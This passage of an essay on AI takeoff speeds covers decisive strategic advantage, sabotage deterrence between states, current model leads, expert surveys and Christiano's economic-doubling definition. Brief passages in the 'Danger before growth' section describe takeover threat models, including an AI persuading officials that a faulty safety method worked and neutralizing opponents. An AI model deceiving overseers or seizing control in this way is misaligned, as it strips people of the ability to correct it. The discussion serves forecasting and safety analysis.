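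The other projects could also form a coalition and share their research. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder than organizing a trade embargo, because AI research depends heavily on a few talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would itself count as a project with a decisive strategic advantage. His conclusion may therefore still hold, but an alliance of thirty countries would be very different from one company, even if, as he suspected, only a few people controlled its AI.

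His sample scenario also has an arithmetic problem. A one-year lead shrinks to six months, which he compares to a lead of 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, six months correspond to only 5 to 50 years. Six months would reach his 30 years only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

A few months after he published the essay, he noticed a more serious mistake. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a project has 300 private ideas. If its rivals discover 100 ideas a year, they need three years to catch up. If they speed up to 1,000 a year, they need less than four months, and the leader would need 3,000 private ideas to stay three years ahead.

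If the projects keep all their ideas to themselves, the leader's stock of ideas grows fast enough to make up for this. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* compares them to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but they remain three seconds apart. Similarly, the follower in Bostrom's example is always six months behind the leader. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the effect is like a strong tailwind pushing both cars, and the time between them shrinks dramatically.

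When progress speeds up, a project needs a shorter lead, but its existing lead also shrinks. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one in the twentieth century. A reader thought that correcting for the shrinking lead made only a marginal difference to his original argument. Kokotajlo replied that the corrected version came close to the opposite conclusion, because a takeoff spread across many projects would make a decisive strategic advantage unlikely.

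He still thought that a company that did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough. Christiano had also agreed that a major power might pull ahead and win a war easily, though he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that a company wouldn't need to fight its government if it could gain control through lobbying and activism.

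How the leader's head start changes therefore depends largely on how much of its progress comes from its own private work. That share would probably rise after the crossover, as public research came to matter less. Faster progress would tend to shrink the head start before the crossover, but afterwards the head start might stay roughly the same length while the capability gap grew. A government that wanted to keep several projects level would find this easier before the crossover.

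### Sabotage before the takeoff ends

A rival that can't catch up might try to stop the leader instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that powerful states won't let a competitor build a superintelligence undisturbed, because the competitor could either lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state has less reason to start such a project if it expects its rivals to sabotage it.

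Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of increasingly serious attacks. Spies could first find out what a project is doing, and then hackers or insiders could secretly sabotage its training. If that failed, a rival could openly attack the computers that run a data centre's cooling or power supply. Missile attacks would come next, followed by threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think such sabotage is already relatively easy, so the standoff doesn't need a treaty to begin.

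For the threat to work, a rival must notice the takeoff, decide what to do and carry out the attack before the leader finishes. It can prepare the attack in advance, and a missile takes less than an hour to arrive, so the slow parts are noticing and deciding. Suppose the rival needs three months from first noticing something to deciding to attack. In Bostrom's twelve-month example, a rival that first noticed something at the crossover would attack just as the leader reached strong superintelligence. If it first noticed something at month six, it would have three months to spare.

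Hendrycks and colleagues mostly have a moderate takeoff in mind. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working a hundred times as fast as a person, and point out that even a tenfold overall speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into one year. A year is probably enough time for intelligence agencies to notice and leaders to act, at least if the project shows a clear sign early on.

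A takeoff of a few days would leave no time for this, so a rival would have to attack beforehand. It could find the data centre easily, because large ones take a long time to build and are visible from satellites. Knowing when to attack would be much harder, since the same building might run ordinary consumer services, which Hendrycks and colleagues want states to spare. They suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site was keeping to agreed limits. Monthly inspections could miss a week-long takeoff, so the limits would have to apply to preparations for a takeoff as well.

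In a slow takeoff, the leader might have time to protect itself by burying its data centre. Building underground takes three to five times as long as ordinary construction, which adds several years and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. That would be too slow for most moderate takeoffs, but not for a takeoff that lasted decades. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that rivals could sabotage the site during construction or threaten something else of value. They also want states to agree not to build such defences, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972.

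*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the possibility that AI will improve surveillance enough to make covert sabotage infeasible. If leading projects also became very resistant to cyberattacks, rivals could threaten them only with ballistic missiles, which would be dangerously unstable, according to the paper. Projects might become this secure during a moderate takeoff too, because an AI already better than human experts could help secure its own project. Deterrence by sabotage therefore needs a takeoff of at least several months, and it works best if rivals act early.

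Even a successful attack might only delay a project. Suppose a rival stops Bostrom's leader at the crossover for six months. The follower reaches the crossover at month fifteen, just as the leader resumes, and both finish at month eighteen. The attack would prevent one project from dominating the other, but the result would be two superintelligences instead of one, unless the follower also expected an attack and stopped. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades, and hope that states will use the time to make their projects more transparent.

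### Leads in 2026

Leads among today's AI developers are short. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into one measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the next longest lead, at a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and July 2026, and that the median model led for about seven weeks.

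A company's lead can outlast its model's time in first place, because the company may replace that model with a newer one of its own before any competitor catches up. Seven weeks may therefore understate the usual gap between companies. But other evidence also suggests a close race. In July 2026, the top three models on a separate index, published by Artificial Analysis (2026), came from three different companies and were only three points apart. The leader's margin had fallen from four points to one since early June.

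Two other comparisons measure how long followers take to reach a level that the leaders have already reached. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been four months behind the best closed models on average. In October 2025, it had found an average lag of three months. It also found that since 2023, Chinese models had been seven months behind American ones on average, with lags ranging from four to fourteen months.

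| Head start, if it lasted until human level | Takeoff of one week | Takeoff of three months | Takeoff of one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks (median time at the top) | No overlap | Overlap | Overlap |
| Four months (open-weight models) | No overlap | No overlap | Overlap |
| Seven months (average for Chinese models) | No overlap | No overlap | Overlap |
| Fourteen months (longest for Chinese models) | No overlap | No overlap | No overlap |

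These gaps are closer to the three short ones among Bostrom's races than to the three long ones. If they lasted, a one-year takeoff would probably involve several projects at once, whereas Bostrom thought it could involve either one or several. The leader might still win decisively if it got from the crossover to strong superintelligence quickly enough. With a seven-week head start, it would have to do so in less than seven weeks to finish before its nearest rival reached the crossover.

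The figures mostly come from models that companies have released or announced, but a takeoff could begin with an unannounced one. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that Anthropic's partners were already using Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws before its public release. Such delays don't affect the comparison if they are equally long at every company. But if one company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a competitor finishes an equally good one in May and releases it in June, the releases are two months apart even though the competitor was four months behind.

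In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published an assessment of how quickly AI research was accelerating at Anthropic. Globaia reports that METR found a faster trend on a version of the Epoch index than Anthropic had published, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. Companies therefore keep some of their ideas secret, as Kokotajlo assumed. A rival government that relied on public rankings could easily underestimate the leader's advantage.

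## The durations reused in explanations, strategy papers and surveys

To compare takeoffs with race leads, Bostrom had to move the boundaries between fast, moderate and slow that he had set one chapter earlier. Other writers moved them further, usually to answer a different question.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord, researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom directed, wrote a short strategy paper on what people working on AI safety should do before anyone knows how long a takeoff will last. They use only two classes, a fast takeoff that lasts months, weeks or days and a slow one that lasts years or decades. This splits Bostrom's moderate class. He counts both a six-month and a five-year takeoff as moderate, but they count the first as fast and the second as slow.

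### Research for a fast takeoff, strategy for a slow one

Cotton-Barratt and Ord think a slow takeoff would probably turn out better. Like Bostrom, they expect safety research to improve once researchers can study the actual machines, which could make their work several times more valuable. Far more people would also join the field. Public concern might match or exceed concern about climate change, and the amount of safety work might grow hundreds of times over.

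A slow takeoff would also give competitors time to catch up, and developers would probably license their AI to many users. Cotton-Barratt and Ord aren't sure that several powerful AIs would be better than one. But they think having several would keep the balance of power closer to what it is now, and that one AI turning against its makers would do less damage.

They conclude that people who can influence how AI develops should generally try to make a slow takeoff more likely, but that safety researchers should mostly prepare for a fast one, because less safety work would be done before it and extra work would therefore make more difference.

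This second argument can outweigh a large difference in likelihood. Suppose every doubling of total safety work reduces the danger by the same amount. If a slow takeoff would attract a hundred times as much work as a fast one, an extra year of research would reduce the danger a hundred times as much in the fast case. Someone who thought a slow takeoff ten times as likely would still expect ten times as much benefit from preparing for a fast one.

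Assuming a fast takeoff would also be a mistake when choosing which kind of AI to build. Cotton-Barratt and Ord give the example of neuromorphic AI, which imitates the structure of the brain. It would probably be hard to understand and control, which would be especially bad in a fast takeoff. But its opaque design might also make it harder for the AI to improve itself quickly, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. A planner who assumed a fast takeoff would overlook this advantage. They suggest that neuromorphic AI may be preferable after all. They also worry that safety researchers who publicize the power of recursive self-improvement might encourage people to build AI that uses it.

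Their two classes suit a question about research better than one about government. A funder can multiply the money for a research field within two or three years, but a treaty usually takes longer. A three-year takeoff could therefore be long enough for safety research to grow but too short for the new institutions Bostrom had in mind.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord also offer two end points. The takeoff could end when AI far exceeds human abilities in almost all areas, or when AI does almost all economically productive work. If the best system went from human level to far beyond it in three months, but firms then took twenty years to hand over their work, the takeoff would be fast by the first end point and slow by the second. The second end point could also come first, since a great many copies of a merely competent AI could take over most jobs before any machine was much smarter than people.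 Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence about slow adoption matters little for Bostrom's takeoff but is directly relevant to the second end point.

### Dates for a moderate takeoff

Alexander (2016) kept Bostrom's three classes and gave them dates in *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction published on LessWrong on 20 September. He described its explanations as loosely adapted from Bostrom's book. He imagined machines that start at the level of a rat in 2020 and gain two points a year on a scale resembling IQ.

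| Level | Slow case: score | Slow case: year | Moderate case: score | Moderate case: year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat | 10 | 2020 | 30 | 2020 |
| Chimpanzee | 30 | 2035 | 60 | 2035 |
| "Village idiot" | 60 | 2050 | 90 | 2050 |
| Average human | 100 | 2070 | 98 | 2054 |
| Einstein | 200 | 2120 | 100 | 2055 |
| As far above Einstein as he is above the village idiot | 340 | 2190 | 110 | 2060 |

Going from the average human to the last row takes 120 years in the slow case and six in the moderate one. The machines improve at the same steady rate in both, and only the spacing of the levels differs. (The slow case mistakenly gives fifteen years for the 20 points between rat and chimpanzee, which should take ten.) The moderate takeoff here involves no self-improvement or acceleration, unlike the one in Bostrom's eighteen-month model.

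*Superintelligence FAQ* justifies the closer spacing with evolution. Rat-like animals took about fifty million years to become chimpanzees, but chimpanzees took only about five million to become people, and the difference between an average person and Einstein is ordinary variation within one species. This is a good reason to doubt the first scale, but the second doesn't follow from it. If machines covered fifty million years of evolution in fifteen years, then at the same rate they would cover the next five million in eighteen months, not the nineteen years in the table. Evolution also provides no evidence about intelligence above Einstein's, where the machines spend five of the six years.

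Those six years may also cover only part of the takeoff, because a machine as far above Einstein as he is above a dull person might still fall well short of strong superintelligence.

A second moderate example in the FAQ takes the history of computer Go and adds fifty years to each date. In 1997, the best program won a prize for beating an eleven-year-old with an eleven-stone head start. By September 2015, no program had beaten a professional without a head start, but in March 2016 one beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. AI with general intelligence might be less intelligent than a smart adult in late 2065 and far smarter than Einstein in 2066. The analogy shows that a program can pass through the range of human skill quickly after years of slow progress. But programs can learn Go and chess by playing against themselves, which few other skills allow.

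Alexander suggests that a fast takeoff would take days or weeks, but his numerical example takes about three months, which is moderate in Bostrom's sense. In the example, an AI as clever as Einstein starts on 1 January at a pace of one breakthrough in AI research every nine days. Each breakthrough shortens the wait for the next by about a tenth, and by the end of March the AI is making one every second. Reaching that pace takes about 130 breakthroughs, half of them in the last two and a half hours.

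| Length of takeoff | Bostrom, chapter 4 | Cotton-Barratt and Ord | *Superintelligence FAQ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three days | Fast | Fast | Fast |
| Six weeks | No class | Fast | Fast |
| Six months | Moderate | Fast | Moderate |
| Six years | Moderate | Slow | Moderate |
| Forty years | Slow | Slow | Slow |

The six-year row matters most in practice. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect a takeoff of that length to attract a lot of new safety work while it is happening. Alexander thinks six years is starting to look too short for people to be sure they know what they are doing. He recommends planning ahead for fast and moderate takeoffs, and would leave only a slow one to later generations.

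He illustrates the danger of waiting with a colony on Mars that has room for ten billion people and doubles its population every twenty years. If the colony starts with a hundred people and ignores overpopulation until the planet is three-quarters full, it will have had centuries to prepare and will have only about eight years left (the FAQ says six). Cotton-Barratt and Ord could reply that a very large effort might fit into those eight years. Whether that would be enough depends on how much of the work has to be done in sequence, which neither paper estimates.

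### Two years and thirty years

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, partly for Bostrom's book. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, and to give the probability that within two years and within thirty years after that there would be "machine intelligence that greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions".

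| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median for two years | Median for thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 10% | 60% |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 65% | 15% | 90% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 10% | 5% | 55% |
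| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 10% | 75% |

Müller and Bostrom concluded that experts gave a fast takeoff a low probability. This is correct as an upper limit, because any takeoff of hours or days would also finish within two years. But so would moderate takeoffs of six or eighteen months, and a respondent who answered 10% might have been thinking only of moderate takeoffs.

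The thirty-year mark has a similar problem. A respondent who expects a takeoff of about five years and one who expects about twenty-five could both answer 10% and 75%, although the first expects a moderate takeoff and the second a slow one. The survey is therefore compatible both with Bostrom's view that a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one and with the opposite view.

The mean answers were 19% for a takeoff within two years and 62% for one within thirty, so respondents on average gave a 43% chance to a takeoff of between two and thirty years, and 38% to one that takes longer or never happens. The medians, 10% and 75%, can't be subtracted in this way. The medians and means also give different impressions of how confident the group was.

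The combined results depend heavily on who answered. *Making AI Inevitable (2025)* notes that about 68% of the respondents came from the survey authors' own conferences. Attendees of the artificial general intelligence conferences supplied 72 of the 170 replies and gave the highest probabilities at both marks. The most cited authors put the chance of superintelligence within thirty years at only 50%. With each group counted equally, the average of the four thirty-year medians is about 64%.

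People who find the whole idea confused may also have declined to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that their questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. To check whether non-respondents held different views, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of them to reply, but only three did. They compared those three replies with the others on when HLMI would arrive, but not on how long the transition to superintelligence would then take. They said they wanted to "gauge the perception" of experts, not obtain well-founded predictions.

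### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked similar questions of much larger groups. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, it surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the first three surveys used almost identical questions, so their results are easier to compare over time than results from surveys with different questions.

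Both surveys call their starting point HLMI, but AI Impacts' is harder to reach than Müller and Bostrom's because machines must be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. If machines matched a typical worker in most professions in 2040, beat people at every task in 2050 and became vastly better in 2052, the transition would take twelve years from Müller and Bostrom's starting point and two from AI Impacts'. Two people with the same expectations could therefore give very different answers to the two surveys.

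*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the answers from the 2016 survey. Respondents gave a median chance of 10% that AI would be vastly better than people at everything within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). They gave a median chance of 20% that technology would improve explosively worldwide within two years of HLMI, and 80% that it would do so within thirty.

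The surveys also asked how likely this argument was to be broadly correct: if AI does nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and in less than five years this feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) compares the results from the first three surveys.

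| Median answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of explosive technological progress two years after HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that the feedback argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Year by which HLMI is as likely as not | 2061 | 2059 | 2047 |

Between 2016 and 2023, researchers moved their forecast for HLMI fourteen years earlier but hardly changed their views on what would follow. Bostrom had warned readers not to confuse when a takeoff starts with how long it lasts, and these researchers seem to have treated the two as separate questions. The median respondent gave an intelligence explosion a substantial chance but did not expect one.

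AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, but only 298 gave a probability for explosive progress and 299 judged the feedback argument. Both groups are still larger than the 170 people who replied to Müller and Bostrom's survey and, unlike theirs, didn't come mainly from the organizers' own conferences.

The technology questions measure something different from a takeoff. Technological progress could become ten times as fast with millions of competent AI researchers working at once, even if none of them was superintelligent. A superintelligence could also exist for some time before new inventions left the laboratory. The question about machines vastly better than people is closer to Bostrom's meaning. In 2022, the median answer to its thirty-year version was 60%. That is lower than Müller and Bostrom's 75%, although a takeoff that starts later should need less time to finish. The difference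 is probably partly due to the samples, since the three groups in the older survey that didn't come from the conferences on artificial general intelligence gave medians between 50% and 60%.

A separate 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), doesn't fit into the series. It asked when machines would collectively be able to perform almost all economically relevant tasks, and called this "human-level" instead of "high-level" machine intelligence. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that the 2019 survey also changed many other questions.

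The most recent results are in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026 from answers collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the median date for HLMI as 2042, compared with 2047 in the 2023 survey. Its figures cover when HLMI will arrive and how dangerous it might be, but not how long superintelligence would take to follow, so they don't show whether researchers now expect a shorter takeoff.

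### What a survey can say about duration

The 2024 survey also shows how much forecasts depend on wording. When AI Impacts asked researchers when every occupation could be automated, the median date was 2098, 56 years after the date for HLMI. Yet a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do nearly every job. Portfolio reports that the survey's authors don't know why the gap is so large. If wording can move an answer by 56 years, it could easily move an estimate of a takeoff from moderate to slow.

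AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 addresses and received replies from about 10%. It thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which it drew its sample. These researchers know the most about how much AI already speeds up AI research, though they may also have financial reasons to be optimistic. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is. Most groups of researchers responded to the 2023 survey at similar rates, which reduces the worry about who chose to answer, but not the worry about whether they know how long a takeoff would last.

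Nobody can score such answers yet, because nobody has observed a complete takeoff, but researchers can score forecasts about shorter periods. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with eighteen months of progress and found that AI experts had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, did worse. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to suspect that experts' dates for HLMI are too late, but people who misjudge how fast AI approaches human level can still be right about what happens afterward.

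Other recent studies use similar words without asking about duration. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines an intelligence explosion as AI "quickly" developing better AI, which then does the same even faster. One interviewee could take "quickly" to mean a week and another ten years. *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and 28% to "slow" progress. These labels describe what AI will be able to do in 2030. A commenter disputes whether the summary reports the experts' answers correctly.

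A survey could separate Bostrom's classes fairly easily by asking for the chance of strong superintelligence within a week, a year, ten years and thirty years of the human baseline. Each respondent would have to answer all four questions about the same two events. Separate questions about the date of each event don't measure the time between them, because the median for one date may come from a different person than the median for the other.

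Separate dates can still show who thinks a takeoff has begun. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that in an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, 22.3% thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) already existed and 5.9% thought superintelligence did. At least 16% therefore believed that AGI existed but superintelligence did not. Unless they thought AGI had arrived only days earlier, these researchers had ruled out a fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense.

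## Slow takeoff redefined by economic doubling times

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) defined "slow takeoff" by economic growth, which researchers can check and agree on even if they disagree about whether AGI already exists. A takeoff is slow in this sense if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. If output doubles within a year without an earlier four-year doubling, the takeoff is fast. Christiano similarly expected an eight-year doubling to come before a two-year one.

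An economy that doubles in *n* years grows by an average of 2^(1/*n*) − 1 a year.

| Time to double | Average growth a year |
|---|---|
| 25 years (roughly the current pace) | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

The 25-year figure comes from *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Even the four-year doubling would require the whole world economy to grow nearly twice as fast as China's did in its fastest decades, when it grew by about 10% a year.

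Growth doesn't have to be even during the four years. Suppose annual growth doubles every year, from 3% to 6%, 12%, 24% and 48%. Output more than doubles over the last four of those years and nearly doubles again the year after. The takeoff would still be slow in Christiano's sense, even though the world would go from ordinary growth to annual doubling in about six years. In his picture of a fast takeoff, annual growth jumps from 3% to 3,000% with no period of 30% growth in between.

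### Why weaker AI should transform the world first

Christiano expected a slow takeoff for two reasons. First, a worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build the worse version first. Second, he thought an AI slightly worse than an extremely powerful one would have almost as large an effect. If the best AI could double the economy in a year, an earlier one might raise annual growth to 50%. He guessed that the two would arrive years apart, rather than months or decades.

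In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano says that history mostly supports this reasoning, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception. He answers several arguments for a fast takeoff by saying that a weaker system would have come first. An AGI might improve itself, but a weaker system would already have been improving itself more slowly. Scaling up a trained model might produce a jump, but somebody would have trained a worse model first.

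He thought the disagreement was mostly about the world just before powerful AGI. People who expected a fast takeoff pictured a world like that of 2018, except that somebody was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, while he pictured one that weaker AI had already transformed. He wrote that a system slightly short of AGI would almost certainly have given its owner such an advantage in 2018, but that in a slow takeoff the owner would face rivals with systems nearly as good.

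Christiano considered the comparison between humans and chimpanzees the best argument against his view. The two have similar brains, but chimpanzees don't have a tenth of our technology. He replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science, whereas developers will try to make every AI useful. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with a company that designs excellent products but forgets to set up a sales department. When it opens one, sales leap from almost nothing to millions, but a company that cared about profit would have opened one years earlier.

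Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees are nearly useless because their intelligence isn't general. Evolution selected our ancestors for things like chipping hand axes and outwitting one another, but the same brains could later build nuclear power plants. A fairly small change in design had produced many new abilities at once, and AI researchers might come across a similar one.

Christiano's reply gives a good reason not to treat evolution as a forecast, but it doesn't show that AI research contains no such change, because companies can only sell the improvements they have found. Since he wrote, they have sold language models to many people while the models were still well below human level in many respects, which fits his expectation that weaker AI would be useful. World output has not come close to doubling in four years, so the larger part of his forecast remains untested.

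### A path that is both slow and moderate

Suppose world output doubles over four years while the best AI is still below the human baseline. The AI reaches that baseline at the end of year four and strong superintelligence two years later.

| Year | Growth in output | Output at year's end (100 at the start) | Best AI at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 119 | Below the human baseline |
| 2 | 19% | 141 | Below the human baseline |
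| 3 | 19% | 168 | Below the human baseline |
| 4 | 19% | 200 | At the human baseline |
| 5 | 35% | 270 | Above it |
| 6 | 60% | 432 | Strongly superintelligent |
| 7 | 100% | 864 | Strongly superintelligent |

This takeoff is slow in Christiano's sense because the four-year doubling ends before the one-year doubling begins, but it is moderate in Bostrom's sense because the AI takes two years to go from human level to strong superintelligence. A minister told that the takeoff would be "slow" might plan for several decades but have only six years, even counting from the start of the faster growth.

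Besides changing the unit, Christiano focused on a different period. Bostrom starts measuring at human level, while Christiano was mainly interested in what happens before then. A takeoff can therefore fall into almost any combination of their categories.

| Output before its first one-year doubling | Time from human level to strong superintelligence | Christiano's class | Bostrom's class |
|---|---|---|---|
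| Doubles over four years | Two days | Slow | Fast |
| Doubles over four years | Two years | Slow | Moderate |
| Doubles over four years | Thirty years | Slow | Slow |
| Grows by 3% a year | Two years | Fast | Moderate |
| Grows by 3% a year | Thirty years | Fast | Slow |

The last combination is unlikely, since firms would have thirty years to put human-level AI to work. The first is easier to imagine. Weaker AI could transform the economy for years before one system went the rest of the way to superintelligence in a weekend. Governments would have had ample warning that AI was important, but almost no time to respond to the takeoff itself.

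### The search for historical precedents

Christiano's test can also be applied to the distant past, when economies grew far more slowly, by replacing one year and four years with *n* years and 4*n* years. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) reports a search for cases in which world output doubled in *n* years without having previously doubled in 4*n* years or less.

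AI Impacts took its estimates from Wikipedia, which drew most of them from a 1998 dataset by the economist J. Bradford DeLong. For each date, it calculated how long the latest doubling had taken. It then looked for a doubling that had finished before this one started and had taken no more than four times as long.

| Period | Time to double | Earlier doubling within four times as long | A fast takeoff by this test? |
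|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 4000 BC | 6,000 years | None on record | Probably |
| 4000 to 3000 BC | 1,000 years | None | Yes |
| The three centuries after AD 1300 | 300 years | One in the 1,200 years up to AD 1200 | No |

The first case roughly coincides with the beginning of agriculture. Earlier records are sparse, so AI Impacts estimated that output had been doubling about every 45,000 years. The third case nearly qualifies, because output didn't double in the 1,200 years before 1300. But output fell between 1100 and 1300, so this is a different kind of acceleration from the one people expect from AI.

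The Industrial Revolution isn't on the list because, by this measure, it was a slow takeoff, with earlier doublings leading up to it. A fast takeoff would be a sharper break with the past than industrialization was. The evidence is better for recent centuries than for ancient ones. There are no accounts of the world economy from 4000 BC, and estimates a thousand years apart can't show a burst of growth between them. AI Impacts also added a note in May 2020 that its spreadsheet was temporarily wrong. The record modestly supports Christiano's forecast, but given the two possible exceptions, "unprecedented" is too strong a word for a fast takeoff.

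### Danger before growth

Kokotajlo, the contact author for that search, later argued that economic growth is a poor measure of takeoff. He cares most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI. More capable AI could cause both that loss and faster growth, but the two might require different AI abilities and take different amounts of time.

An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run would be far too expensive to replace most workers, but a political faction might still pay for its advice. Accelerating the whole economy also requires new products, factories and tests, which can take longer than seizing power. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in only two years. Kokotajlo thought that an AI might not need a conquest if it could persuade officials that a faulty safety method had worked and that its critics were paranoid. Governments in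 a cold war might also keep their best systems to themselves, in which case little of the benefit would reach the economy.

His main historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. World output didn't clearly accelerate until about 1850. He concluded that other societies had lost control of their future well before the growth statistics showed anything unusual.

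A reader replied that Europe had been growing unusually fast long before 1700. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, 0.39% from 1500 to 1700, and 0.76% from 1700 to 1820. Even 0.14% was fast over five centuries, since it doubled the population. Kokotajlo accepted that the example supported him less than he had thought, but he kept his more general argument, which doesn't depend on when Europe's rise began.

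He also described a takeoff that would count as slow under Christiano's test even though the danger came suddenly. In this scenario, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI is clever enough to neutralize its opponents, but too expensive to transform the economy at once. Economic output later doubles over four years and then over one year, long after people have lost control.

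Kokotajlo would rather call a takeoff slow if, before the point of no return, people know about the risks and have seen smaller accidents, several projects are competing with varied systems, and the world has already become strange. He conceded that these conditions are less precise than a doubling time, but thought they came closer to what people wanted to know.

According to Kokotajlo, Christiano still expected growth to accelerate first, because he thought companies would develop AI products much faster than past inventions and so could deploy each generation widely before a much better one appeared. This is a better reply to the point about factories and product tests than to the one about secrecy, because a government that hoards its best AI doesn't try to deploy it widely.

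Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) also disagreed about whether useful AI could reach the economy in time. Yudkowsky argued that regulators would delay self-driving cars even after the technology worked. He also argued that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day but then had to wait for approval, so an AI that designed one in an hour would hardly change the total time. He was willing to predict that no four-year doubling would occur before a one-year doubling, provided that an AI consuming the solar system within days counted as a one-year doubling.

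Yudkowsky also doubted that visible changes would make governments respond sensibly. The Covid pandemic arrived in fairly predictable waves, he said, but regulators kept to their leisurely pace and rich countries didn't rush to build more vaccine factories once they had enough for themselves. If he is right, people might not act on the warning that a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would provide.

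### Gradual progress that reaches the economy late

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides output into a part from AI and a part from everything else. If the AI part starts very small and grows steadily, it remains too small to affect total output much until shortly before it dominates the economy. AI could therefore progress gradually while world output seemed to jump.

A long reply, evidently by Christiano himself, tests this with a simple model in which AI can do anything people do, so total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose human output stays at 1 and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling starts when AI output reaches 1, as the total goes from 2 to 1 + 3 = 4. Four years earlier, AI output was only 1/81, so the total was about 1.01. Total output therefore almost doubled over those four years, and a little growth in human output would complete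 the doubling.

The same calculation works for other rates. Let AI output multiply by *g* each year, let human output grow by 3%, and let *A* be AI output as a share of human output when the first one-year doubling starts. Then

1.03 + *gA* = 2(1 + *A*), so *A* = 0.97/(*g* − 2).

| Yearly multiple of AI output, *g* | *A* | Growth in total output over the previous four years | Christiano's class |
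|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 194% | 3.1-fold | Slow |
| 3 | 97% | 2.2-fold | Slow |
| 4 | 49% | 1.7-fold | Fast |
| 10 | 12% | 1.3-fold | Fast |

The border is at about 3.2. Every path in the table is smooth, and slow and fast takeoffs differ only in how steeply AI output rises.

The reply's author thought that AI output was already more than tripling each year, but expected several things to slow this growth. AI systems and people would do better together than separately, new computers take time to build, and investment can't keep rising as quickly once companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars. But a large share of AI systems might work on AI research, and that research could start to accelerate when they did the work of millions of people, long before they did the work of billions.

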